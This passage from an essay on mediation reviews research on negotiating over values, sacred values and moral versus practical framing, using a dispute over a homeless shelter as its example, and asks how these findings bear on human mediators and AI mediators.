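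The extra compromises are odd given Enoch's contrast between preferences and moral objections, because these negotiators moved towards the middle when they had values to defend. Schuster and colleagues suggest that people driven by values care more about limiting the harm on each issue than about getting the best overall result. A parent who thinks this way would accept a somewhat later opening and a few patrols, because she would get something on both issues. The trade would give her exactly the hours she wants, but she would have to give up one protection for the children entirely.

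If that explanation is right, reframing a value as an interest may make people readier to give up one thing entirely in return for another, rather than softer in general. For street patrols this is probably harmless, but it would matter a great deal if they gave up something the town owed to people sleeping outdoors. The finding may also depend on the task. The travel managers had ready-made neutral sites to choose from, whereas Illes cites earlier research in which people negotiating over values were less willing to compromise.

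The simulated company followed the same script in both versions, but participants in the values version were more inclined to see its offers as selfish (an average of 4.02 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale). Among the 191 people who reached the best available agreement, those with values to defend were less satisfied with the negotiation (4.79 against 5.47), unless they had first read advice on how to negotiate.

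These results don't quite settle the argument between Greene and Sinclair about why people are stubborn, because equal points don't guarantee that people care equally. Ten of the 149 participants in the interests version failed a check on whether they had read their instructions, compared with two of the 143 in the values version. Schuster and colleagues think mentioning values may have drawn people further into their role. If so, belief and depth of feeling rose together in the laboratory too.

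Illes reports experiments by Kouzakova and colleagues in which participants considered the same disagreement as a matter of either values or resources. Those who saw it as a matter of values felt more personally involved and saw less common ground. Their cardiovascular responses also matched a pattern that psychologists associate with threat, while a dispute over resources produced the pattern associated with a manageable challenge. According to Illes, instructing people to play down the values and stress the interests made them feel less involved and could help them see common ground.

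This is close to what a mediator does when she reframes, and it supports the claim that describing a dispute differently can by itself calm people down. But the parent and the backer may see common ground and still disagree about what the town owes the homeless. If so, a mediator who makes them feel closer has improved the mood of the meeting and may have made their picture of the disagreement less accurate.

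### Anger about a value

Negotiators often give ground when the other side gets angry. The experiments in *Be hard on the interests and soft on the values* (2012) confirmed this for conflicts over interests but not over values. People thought expressions of anger were more unfair in conflicts over values and, in a second study, were also more likely to retaliate or escalate.

A mediator who restates an accusation usually removes both the anger and the moral judgment, but she could remove only the anger. "You are gambling with our children" might become "I think it is wrong to place this risk on children who had no say in it." The backers would still hear that someone thinks they are doing wrong, but they would have less reason to retaliate. The 2012 experiments support removing the anger, most of all when the complaint is a moral one, but they give no reason to restate the complaint as a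 want. Software that rewrites messages could also remove the anger and keep the moral judgment, if its designers asked for it.

### Discussing the values first or setting them aside

How to handle a dispute that involves values matters more to a mediator than whether values are harder to negotiate. In *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988) compared two ways of doing this. Pairs of participants had to resolve differences on issues that involved both values and interests.

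Some pairs took a "values-first" approach, meant to ease the negotiation by helping the two sides understand their differences in values. Others took an "interests-first" approach and focused on their interests separately from those differences. This is the "delinking" in the article's subtitle, and it is the closest these experiments come to interest reframing. In a comparison group, the parties' interests followed directly from their values, and they did no exercise beforehand to help them understand those values.

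In the shelter dispute, a values-first mediator would spend an evening discussing what the town owes people with nowhere to sleep and what it may ask of the families next door. Nobody would make an offer until the next meeting. An interests-first mediator would begin with hours and patrols and not discuss duty. Without either approach, the two sides would start bargaining at once, with the parent believing that patrols follow from her duty to protect children and the backer believing that patrols insult people who have done nothing wrong.

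Pairs in the values-first and interests-first groups resolved more of their differences than pairs in the comparison group, and their view of the negotiating climate improved more. The two approaches differed in the negotiating process, with values-first pairs more cooperative than interests-first pairs in discussing the issues from their initial positions.

The findings of Druckman and colleagues support part of the case for interest reframing. Keeping values out of a negotiation appears to be better than letting people bargain, without preparation, over matters they see as direct consequences of their values. Unprepared bargaining of this kind, which is what happens when a mediator does nothing about the values, was the worst of the options they tried.

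The 1988 experiment compared reframing with a serious alternative that kept the values in view. That alternative also produced more resolutions, with more cooperation along the way, which counts against the view that a mediator must drop the moral language to get an agreement. Comparing reframing with a shouting match is a weaker test, since reframing will usually win. The alternative also avoids the problems of accuracy and fairness that the philosophers raised, because nobody has to restate a moral claim as a want.

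Setting values aside should also take less time, and it doesn't require two people who think each other wicked to do an exercise in mutual understanding. If the shelter has to open before the first frost, the time saved could be reason enough to choose this approach.

It is less clear why the values-first approach worked. In a follow-up also titled *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, Druckman and Broome (1991) separated knowing the other side better from liking it more, which the earlier exercises may have produced together. Reducing either made people less willing to reach compromise agreements. Druckman and Broome concluded that the combination may explain why the facilitation succeeded in 1988.

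So the talk about values may have been mainly a chance for two people to get to know and like each other, which a shared meal might also provide to some extent. If liking matters that much, a discussion of values could easily backfire when it leaves the parties liking each other less. Some of the Dutch mediators whom Illes interviewed had a similar worry. The 1988 exercises aimed at understanding, so the experiment gives no reason to expect good results from a discussion of values in which people take turns at a town meeting's open microphone calling each other cruel and reckless.

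The interests-first condition is also hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. Researchers who write the roles can decide how closely a party's interests depend on her values, while a mediator can only change what the parties discuss. The backer may politely discuss patrol schedules for an hour while still believing that every patrol is an insult, and if the talks touch on that belief, the link between interests and values will return. Delinking is therefore probably more complete in the laboratory than it would be in a real mediation.

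A mediator can use both approaches. *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility*, a working paper by Druckman (1992), lists separating ideologies from the issues among the factors that should make agreement easier. It also lists breaking large issues into smaller ones, studying the issues jointly with the other side before the talks, and being familiar with the other side's positions. Druckman expected some of these factors to matter at particular stages. Playing down ideology belongs to the preparation, while near the end flexibility can mean leaving a contentious issue unresolved to get an agreement. For the town, that could mean signing a plan for hours and patrols that does not address what anyone owes the homeless.

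Few practitioners seem to work the way the experimenters did. Illes reports that of the 19 Dutch mediators, only two described separating the value conflict from the resource conflict, and two described moving the parties from views to interests. Nine listed the parties' concerns or interests, but the mediators also thought that making such a list might do harm in a value conflict. According to Illes, Prein advises having the parties share their divergent views, but nobody had studied this in value conflicts. The values-first condition of 1988 comes close to testing that advice, with fairly encouraging results.

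### Thinking well of the other party

If liking explains part of the 1988 result, a mediator might try to increase liking directly. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs negotiate over either resources or values. Before negotiating, people in some pairs affirmed the other party by thinking positively about them. Other pairs received an intervention that stressed a shared identity, one about transaction costs, or no intervention.

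Pairs with a value conflict generally reached lower joint outcomes than pairs with a resource conflict. After affirmation, the value pairs did better than the resource pairs. Stressing a shared identity did not raise the value pairs' joint outcomes. The study had only about sixteen pairs in each of its eight conditions (127 in total), so the reversal after affirmation deserves some caution until other researchers have replicated it.

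Affirmation succeeded but stressing a shared identity did not, even though mediators like to remind people of what they have in common, as did the administrators whom O'Leary and Ryan observed. Harinck and Druckman suggest that positive concern for the other negotiator may work better than stressing what the parties share. They also found that forcing (trying to push through one's own solution) and logrolling helped explain why the type of conflict affected the outcome.

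Researchers disagree about why affirmation helps. Illes cites earlier work in which naming an opponent's good qualities increased the sense of a shared identity, and credits this with helping people handle the conflict better. This explanation is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which appeals to shared identity failed and affirmation succeeded. Harinck and Druckman instead propose that affirmation made people defend their own opinions less and attend more to their own interests. For example, a parent who has stopped defending her opinion about the homeless may find it easier to notice that opening hours matter to her three times as much as patrols.

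The mediator's style also matters. In *Values and interests*, Harinck and Druckman (2019) combined explicit or implicit affirmation with either a directive mediator, who steers the parties towards a settlement, or a facilitative one, who helps them find their own. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator produced the best joint outcomes. Explicit affirmation with a facilitative mediator also looked favourable, though the evidence for it was weaker. Mediators and designers of AI mediators therefore can't assume that affirmation will help regardless of how the rest of the session is run.

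Schuster and colleagues point out that some people will refuse to think kindly of an opponent, and that mutual praise can seem out of place in a professional dispute. As an alternative, they gave half of the travel managers a short piece of advice to read before negotiating. The advice was to be collaborative, curious and creative, and to look for a solution that fitted both sides' "values and interests". It included no instruction to stop thinking of the issues as values.

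The advice did not lead people defending values to make better trades, but it raised their satisfaction with the best available agreement from 4.79 to 5.22, close to the level of people negotiating over nightlife. Their respect for the other side as a person of equal worth rose from 5.40 to 5.84, again on a seven-point scale, although Schuster and colleagues treated that comparison as exploratory. So at least some of the bad feeling in a value conflict can go away even though the parties still see it as one.

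More satisfaction is good when the agreement is already the best one available, as it was for these participants. But the same advice would do people a disservice if it made them more content with a lopsided agreement. The experiment couldn't test whether it has that effect, because the simulated company never accepted a lopsided agreement in its own favour as its final offer.

### From assigned values to real ones

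The only values the travel managers had at stake were those in their company's code. To strengthen their attachment to the role, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with five suggestive statements about sustainability, and 94% agreed with all five. Many probably do care about the environment, but they had known about this dispute for only a few minutes, they exchanged three rounds of offers with a company that didn't exist, and nobody had insulted them. Even this light treatment changed how people bargained, which suggests that the effect of values is easy to trigger. But the experiment doesn't show much about how easily anyone could undo that effect after months of public accusations.

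The participants were not all undergraduates (their average age was 36), but Schuster and colleagues acknowledge more serious limits, including the fixed list of sites. Some participants suggested in their closing comments hotels with high environmental standards that would also promote local culture, but the scoring did not allow for such a deal. People arguing openly about values might come up with such ideas more often than people trading points, so a fixed scoring table may understate what a discussion of values can achieve.

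The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Harinck is an author of the experiments from 2004, 2017, 2019 and 2022, and Druckman is an author of those from 1988, 1991, 2017 and 2019. Results from real mediation are similar but harder to interpret. Illes cites a 1996 analysis by Bercovitch and Houston in which mediation succeeded in 70% of conflicts over resources and 50.4% of disputes over ideology. Ideological disputes may differ from the others in many ways besides involving values, so we can't conclude from these figures that mediation would have been more likely to succeed if such a dispute had been described as one over resources.

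People's firmness about a value can also depend on their alternatives to an agreement. Illes describes research by Tenbrunsel and colleagues (2009) on negotiations over sacred values, meaning values that their holders refuse to trade for any material benefit. Negotiators with a good alternative to an agreement treated those values as sacred, while those with a poor alternative traded them away. Tenbrunsel and colleagues called such values "pseudo-sacred", reasoning that a truly sacred value would not depend on the alternatives.

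That label may be unfair to people with poor alternatives. A parent who can afford to move her child to another school can keep opposing the shelter, while one who can't may accept the site in return for a crossing guard and still believe just as strongly that the town has wronged her. A mediator who took her acceptance as proof that she had only wanted a safer crossing would be overlooking her lack of options. An AI mediator could make the same mistake if it inferred people's priorities from the offers they accept.

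## Field experiments on sacred values

In most of those experiments, people got their values from an instruction sheet. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people who already had values at stake in a violent conflict: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. A viable Palestinian state would require many of the settlers to leave their homes. The refugees claim a right to return to former homes inside Israel, a major obstacle to a two-state settlement.

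All of the participants opposed compromise on these issues. Ginges and colleagues counted an issue as sacred to anyone who refused to trade it for peace, no matter how much their people would gain. By that test, 46% of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54% of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, and about 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred. The others had strong preferences, which they might give up under extreme circumstances.

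### Three versions of a peace deal

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal, chosen at random. In the basic version of one deal for settlers, "Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria" (the West Bank), take in no refugees, and exist beside a Palestinian state. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit, in which the United States "would give Israel 1 billion dollars a year" for a century. The rest read the basic deal with a symbolic concession, in which "Palestinians would give up any claims to their right of return". This concession had no practical benefit for the settlers because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

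As a negotiator would expect, the material benefit made people with strong preferences less angry about the deal and less supportive of violent opposition to it. Among people who held the issue sacred, the same benefit increased both anger and support for violence. This difference appeared in every experiment with settlers and students. Refugees who held the right of return sacred reacted like the settlers and students who held their own issues sacred.

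The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on these people. It roughly halved students' odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518) and refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack (0.519). It cut settlers' odds of intense support for a violent response to a quarter of what they were, so if half of the settlers would have shown such support without the concession, a fifth would show it with the concession. Participants did not become noticeably more confident that the deal would be carried out, so the concession probably did not work by making the other side seem more reliable.

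### Why the same offer calms some people and enrages others

Some settlers had moved for economic reasons and others out of religious or ideological belief. Suppose a mediator tells one of each, "What you both need is a secure home and a decent income." The settler who came for cheap housing may start to think about what it would take for him to leave, but the one who believes God gave his people the land may think the mediator has put a price on it.

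These experiments are the strongest evidence against interest reframing for people like the second settler. Those participants had a real stake in the conflict, and the material offer increased their support for violence, whereas laboratory negotiators with values to defend mostly lost points and satisfaction. The experiments also support interest reframing for people like the first settler, who lived through the same conflict and read the same deals, but became less opposed when the deal offered them something they could use.

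Average reactions can hide this split. Suppose a benefit lowers opposition by one point among the 54% of settlers with strong preferences and raises it by one point among the other 46%. Average opposition would fall by only 0.08 points, so the offer would seem to have almost no effect. With the same reactions among the refugees, average opposition would rise by 0.6 points. An AI mediator that chose proposals by average predicted approval would miss the split. To avoid this, it would need to identify who holds what sacred, which language models may or may not be able to do from what people write.

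The experiments did not test interest reframing directly, since they added benefits to a deal without redescribing the dispute. Every benefit was also a reward for giving up the sacred thing. The equivalent in the shelter dispute would be offering each family near the school $1,000 a year to stop objecting. A crossing guard is also a material benefit, but would help protect the children, which is what the parents say they care about. The experiments give less reason to expect outrage at this kind of offer.

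Another deal for settlers also backfired, even though the added benefit was "peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism" rather than cash. Few interests a mediator could name are more respectable than safety.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues explain these reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel et al., 2000). They argue that part of being a parent, a friend or a loyal citizen is refusing to compare certain things with money. On this view, someone who works out what her friendship is worth in dollars has already stopped being a friend. They distinguish taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value against an ordinary good such as money, from tragic trade-offs, in which someone has to weigh one sacred value against another.

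In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that he decided quickly and easily, and others read that he thought long and hard.

When the choice was tragic, people thought better of Robert if he took his time. Their outrage averaged 3.18 on a seven-point scale if he decided slowly and 4.37 if he decided quickly. When the choice was between Johnny and the money, people thought less of him if he took his time. Outrage averaged 1.51 if he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 if he saved him after thinking for a long time. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

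Mediators usually encourage people to take their time over a trade-off. This is good advice when both values in the trade-off are sacred, but it could make matters worse when only one is. A parent may be offended merely because someone asks her how many points her daughter's safety is worth. AI systems that lead each party through priorities and trade-offs before a mediation, like the one Bergen and Kraus built, routinely ask questions of this kind.

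What counts as taboo also varies between communities. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt a child. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly annoyed. A mediator therefore can't assume that the parties will find an offer reasonable just because the mediator does.

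According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people nonetheless often accept taboo trade-offs when someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives examples of both. People are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when told that this is the only way to save lives. They also find a trade-off less objectionable when it is described in vague terms such as "costs and benefits" and "analysis".

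Calling a trade-off tragic can describe it more accurately. In the shelter dispute, the schoolchildren's safety does have to be weighed against the lives of people sleeping outside in January, and a mediator who says so acknowledges both moral claims. Calling a trade-off routine seems to work by hiding what people object to. Interest reframing is closer to this second approach, so when it succeeds with people who hold something sacred, the reason may be that they didn't notice what they were trading.

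### Are some values only "pseudo-sacred"?

Some researchers doubt that people mean it when they say no benefit could justify compromising a sacred value. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. For example, a town that calls every child's life priceless still has a limited budget for road safety.

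The claim that sacredness depends on a negotiator's alternatives is stronger than the experiment behind it. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) had 212 business students play either a lumber company or a Native American tribe that held a forest sacred. Before negotiating, some wrote a passionate statement of their principles and others outlined their approach. When both sides had good prospects in court, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the others. With about 25 pairs in each group, the difference was about four pairs. When both sides had poor prospects in court, writing about principles made no significant difference.

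The students were only playing a tribe, so the experiment is weak evidence of how members of a real one would behave. Giving up one grove might also save three, because the company could cut down the whole forest if the tribe lost in court. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge that having no agreement can threaten a value more than a concession does. In Tetlock's terms, the tribe's choice is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one.

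The anthropologist Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod reject the sceptical view for a different reason. In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), they give the example of the Lakota Sioux, who are poor but have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills. Saying that the Sioux are holding out for something they value more, such as their identity as a people, predicts nothing, because an explanation of that kind can fit any refusal after the fact.

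Atran and Axelrod also describe interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers about how much compensation society should give a bomber's family. Interviewees found ten thousand dinars more acceptable than a hundred thousand, and a million much less acceptable than either. They would accept a little help for a family that had lost a wage earner or a house, but a large sum would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money. If these values simply had a high price, larger offers should have been more acceptable.

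Neither side can cite the decisive test, a large, real offer to people who hold something sacred. Survey respondents who refuse a billion dollars give up no money, and the sceptics may well be right that some of them would accept a real offer. But a mediator who wrongly assumes that a value is negotiable insults someone, and the 2007 experiments suggest how that person may react.

### How well the findings hold up

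The most informative follow-up concerned Iran's nuclear programme, which, unlike Jerusalem, had no long religious history. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed 1,997 Iranians online for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010). In the larger of two experiments, 1,418 of them considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others added a threat of sanctions if Iran refused.

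Fourteen percent of respondents held the nuclear energy programme sacred. They approved of the deal less, and predicted more anger about it, when it came with money or a threat. Their suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain this. The money made no difference to the other 86%, so the 2007 result for people who did not hold the issue sacred, which matters most to supporters of interest reframing, did not replicate. If a material benefit angers those who hold the issue sacred and does not sway anyone else, there is little reason to offer it.

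In the smaller experiment, Dehghani and colleagues asked 579 people about nuclear weapons, which 13% held sacred, and found no backfire. They concluded that the effect was specific to nuclear energy. The evidence for a difference is weak, however, because only 75 people in that experiment held weapons sacred, and a direct comparison of the two experiments was not statistically significant. Still, people can apparently say that no benefit would be great enough without becoming angrier when someone offers one. A mediator who asks people what they hold sacred will learn whom to be careful with, but not exactly how they will react.

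Both studies relied partly on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) is then half what the usual two-tailed test would give. The main backfire results from 2007 had reported p-values below 0.01, so they would stay under the conventional 0.05 threshold if doubled. The Iranian result for approval would rise from 0.04 to 0.08 and no longer meet the threshold, though the result for anger came from a two-tailed test. The average drop in settlers' support for violence after a symbolic concession had a p-value of about 0.06 even on the one-tailed test.

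The researchers measured "support for violence" by asking settlers and refugees to predict how much their own group would support violent opposition. They didn't measure whether anyone took part in violence. They randomly assigned the deals but couldn't randomly assign sacred values, so people who held an issue sacred may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their reactions.

Scientific American mentions a similar backfire among Indonesian students at Islamic schools, whom Ginges and Atran asked about giving up their belief in sharia. *Sacred Values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reports that Palestinians who held the central issues sacred were also less open to social influence. More recently, *What Sustains Wars* cautiously repeated the warning, saying that attempts to buy off committed fighters "could well backfire". The results therefore extend to three countries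 or territories beyond Israel's settlers, but Atran, Ginges or both worked on most of this research, and confirmation from unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* offers a more hopeful picture of material benefits. It used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each public valued 256 possible deals, and both publics preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included changes to daily life, namely freedom of movement, access to holy sites and prisoner releases, as well as the largely symbolic recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. This can be consistent with the 2007 results, since a public can favour a package overall while a committed minority finds it intolerable. It also suggests that a mediator needn't choose between practical benefits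 and recognition.

### What to offer instead

Atran and Axelrod see their advice as an extension of *Getting to Yes*. They count protecting a sacred value among a party's interests, so they would have a negotiator look for ways to protect it. They recommend reframing the meaning of the value or the gesture that acknowledges it, while keeping the moral language.

An apology can make a material settlement possible. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it would not discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews. After negotiations over the text, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in a speech to parliament. Reparations followed, and the money could then be part of an acknowledgement of guilt rather than a substitute for one.

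Adenauer also said that the overwhelming majority of Germans had abominated the crimes, although, as Atran and Axelrod point out, most had at least acquiesced. His apology was partly untrue, but it was good enough to begin a reconciliation. Other apologies failed because they seemed insincere or hedged. When Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, apologized for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he blamed a few soldiers whose conduct he called un-American, and many people in the Arab world angrily dismissed the apology.

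Showing respect is often easier than apologizing. A party can call its opponents by the name they prefer, or give them something they value more than it does. In 1971 the United States sent a table tennis team to China and lost match after match, which mattered little to Americans and a great deal to the Chinese. Ariel Sharon, Israel's prime minister, reportedly came to regret berating the Gaza settlers for wasting money and endangering soldiers, and thought he should have called them heroes making another sacrifice for their country. But showing respect is easy only when it doesn't violate the giver's own values. Allowing headscarves in French state schools would seem a small gesture to most Americans, but many French people would see it as a betrayal of equality.

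People can also narrow a value without giving it up. Atran and Axelrod suggest that if Palestinians took "Jerusalem" to mean its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount, Israel might accept a Palestinian capital there. Or negotiators can use a value's ambiguity. The United States had promised to accept only "unconditional surrender" from Japan, then interpreted those words so that the emperor could keep his title. In the shelter dispute, the parents could still insist that the town must never gamble with children's safety, but agree that with a separate entrance and a night guard, the shelter isn't a gamble.

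The danger of ambiguity is that the two sides may understand their agreement differently. If the backers think "a safe shelter" means one with a guard, and the parents think it means one that turns away anyone with a criminal record, the quarrel will return the first time someone with a record arrives. The mediator may have known this when she chose the word "safe."

The 2007 experiments tested symbolic concessions, including an apology and recognition of the other side's rights. They did not test narrowing a value or using its ambiguity. For those methods, Atran and Axelrod rely on historical cases they chose themselves, which show that the methods are possible but not how often they work.

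Atran and Axelrod's interviews with leaders in early 2007 suggest that material interests should enter the negotiation after symbolic concessions. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return, and did so more emphatically when the offer included American aid: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology was important "but only as a beginning", because people had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was prepared to consider two states if the Palestinian factions recognized a Jewish state, but he also wanted new textbooks and a border that kept the main airport out of missile range.

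For these leaders, recognition had to come before bargaining but could not replace it. Atran and Axelrod think that leaving sacred matters until last, as negotiators often do, blocks agreement even on mundane ones. Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, told them that after the Palestine Liberation Organization recognized Israel, most Israelis stopped seeing rule over the West Bank as a matter of survival. If he was right, a mediator may be able to treat an issue as a conflict of interests after an act of recognition, even if doing so earlier would have caused outrage.

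The mediator can't make the concession herself, because it has to come from the opponent. She can ask the backers privately whether they regret calling the parents cruel, and pass on the apology if they do. Software that rewrites messages could easily add "we respect your concern for your children" to a message whose writer feels no such respect. The parents might soften at first, but nobody would have made the concession they were responding to, and they could feel doubly insulted when they found out.

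## Experiments on moral and practical wording

Ginges and colleagues used a test that classifies an issue as either sacred to a person or not. Many opinions that aren't sacred still have some moral force, which psychologists measure as moral conviction, the degree to which a person ties an attitude to beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. They have studied whether people with stronger moral conviction compromise less, and whether a page of text can strengthen or weaken that conviction. The second question matters more for interest reframing, because a mediator who reframes a dispute changes only the words.

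### Measuring moral conviction

Researchers usually measure whether people see an issue as moral by asking them, rather than deciding in advance which issues count as moral. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) lists the standard survey questions, such as how far your feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions". People answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

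This is sensible because people differ so much in what they treat as a moral question. Skitka and colleagues point out that smoking was once a matter of taste but has become more of a moral question over the past 50 or 60 years. Abortion is a matter of religious doctrine for some people, while others would prefer to have protection against an unwanted pregnancy. In the shelter dispute, two parents might carry the same placard, one because she expects noise and the other because she thinks the plan is immoral. Interest reframing would probably suit the first parent better than the second. A mediator, or an AI system that interviews the parties beforehand, could tell them apart with two short questions.

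People with strong moral convictions tend to believe that their views are objectively true and hold for all times and cultures. Across 21 issues in three studies that Skitka and colleagues review, strength of moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with the first belief and 0.44 with the second. People with strong convictions are also less willing to let a procedure settle the matter, so a council vote on the shelter may not end the quarrel.

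Ryan's *No Compromise* (2017) found in three studies that people with moralized attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, the best predictors of refusal to compromise were how extreme a person's position was and whether she connected it to right and wrong. How important she considered the issue and how much it affected her personally did not predict refusal.

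This gives some support to Greene's view that people are stubborn because they believe they are right, over Sinclair's suggestion that they are stubborn because they care so deeply. The evidence isn't decisive, because a survey question about importance captures only part of what Sinclair meant. It is also correlational, so people who dislike compromise for some other reason may be describing their opinions as moral to justify refusing it.

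Researchers have to change moral conviction to learn whether it causes the refusal. Two ways of rewriting an argument may change that conviction. Moral reframing appeals to the listener's own values, while practical wording argues from cost or feasibility and is closer to interest reframing.

### Arguing from the listener's values

Much of the evidence for moral reframing comes from experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. To test whether people use moral reframing without prompting, they first asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered the successful ones a chance to win $50. About 74% appealed to values that liberals tend to stress, such as equal rights. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, and 34% wrote something that contradicted conservative values. Conservatives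 asked to persuade liberals to support making English the official language did much the same.

In four further experiments, of 258 to 306 participants each, Feinberg and Willer wrote the arguments themselves. Conservatives who read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than conservatives who read about the history of skiing. The usual argument from equality did not change conservatives' support. Liberals who read that the armed forces help poor people achieve equal standing were about half a point more favourable to military spending than liberals who read that the military unifies the nation.

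In one of these messages, the argument for universal health care was that uninsured people mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. Conservatives who read it supported the Affordable Care Act more than those who read that health care is a right. A backer of the shelter could similarly tell the parents that homeless people carry diseases and should be kept off the streets. This might win votes, but it would insult the people the shelter is meant to house.

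Later results have been mixed. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2018) tested the technique on support for the candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. If moral reframing works, liberals and conservatives should respond to different arguments. In the paper's second study, this difference was not significant for two of the three measures and only marginally significant for the third. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports another test, in which different moral appeals changed liberals' support for AI but not conservatives'.

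Researchers have tried moral reframing most often on environmental issues, where two preregistered replications failed. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their predictions and methods before collecting data, so they can't later choose an analysis because it supports their theory. Kim, Hammond and Milfont, in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, found no evidence that appeals to loyalty, authority or purity narrowed the gap between conservatives and everyone else. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, ran two studies to replicate a 2016 experiment with patriotic messages, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, and neither reproduced its result.

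The largest test was more favourable. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to act on climate change. One was a passage about keeping America's natural wonders pure and sacred, followed by a writing exercise. Compared with no message, it added 6 percentage points (7 among Republicans) to a combined score for donating and for promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels.

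Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here d was 0.21 overall and 0.23 for Republicans. With a d of about 0.2, the average person who received the message scores higher than roughly 58% of people who didn't. The effect is small but could be useful in a national campaign.

It's less clear that this result supports moral reframing in particular. If the passage worked because purity is a conservative value, it should have worked much better on Republicans than on the whole sample, but it worked only slightly better. The comparison group also didn't read an argument based on another value. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes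 by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little by party. None of the ten increased donations.

The results may be weak partly because researchers have guessed people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that instead asked people about their values, with 3,455 participants. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that appealed to a person's actual top value helped modestly, but messages that appealed to the wrong one backfired among moderates and conservatives. An AI mediator that inferred the parents' values from their party or postcode could therefore do worse than one that didn't adapt its wording to their values.

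Unlike a printed message, a chatbot can ask about a person's values and adjust its argument during the conversation, but this adjustment may add little. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided or tainted the 2020 US election. In some conversations, an AI fitted its replies to the person's values, and in others to the information behind the claim. Both kinds of conversation reduced people's confidence in their claims, compared with a conversation on another subject or a plain statement that the claim was false, and their effects did not differ significantly. The people who had been surest about the fraud changed their minds the most.

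These conversations concerned a question of fact, so values may have mattered little. Whether votes were miscounted is closer to the question of whether shelters raise crime than to the question of what a town owes people without homes. The result still suggests that, on the factual part of the shelter dispute, an AI could answer the parents' questions about crime directly, without tailoring the answer to their moral values.

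### Arguing from cost

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) suspected that people who change their minds for moral reasons might then hold the new opinion as a moral conviction and refuse to bargain over it. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, they compared moral and practical arguments in three online experiments with Americans.

The first experiment had 2,151 participants and concerned crime-surveillance technology. The second had 1,590 and concerned algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire. In both, participants first read a neutral description of the technology and gave their opinions. At least a week later, some reread the description alone, and others reread it with a moral or practical argument against the technology. The moral arguments used words such as "harm", "immoral" and "liberty", while the practical argument was that the technology was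 costly and inefficient. The third experiment used the hiring messages with 1,015 new participants in a single session and added measures of compromise.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, in each case compared with people who read only the neutral description.

| Outcome | Moral message | Cost message |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to the technology | 0.42 to 0.78 higher | 0.43 to 0.67 higher |
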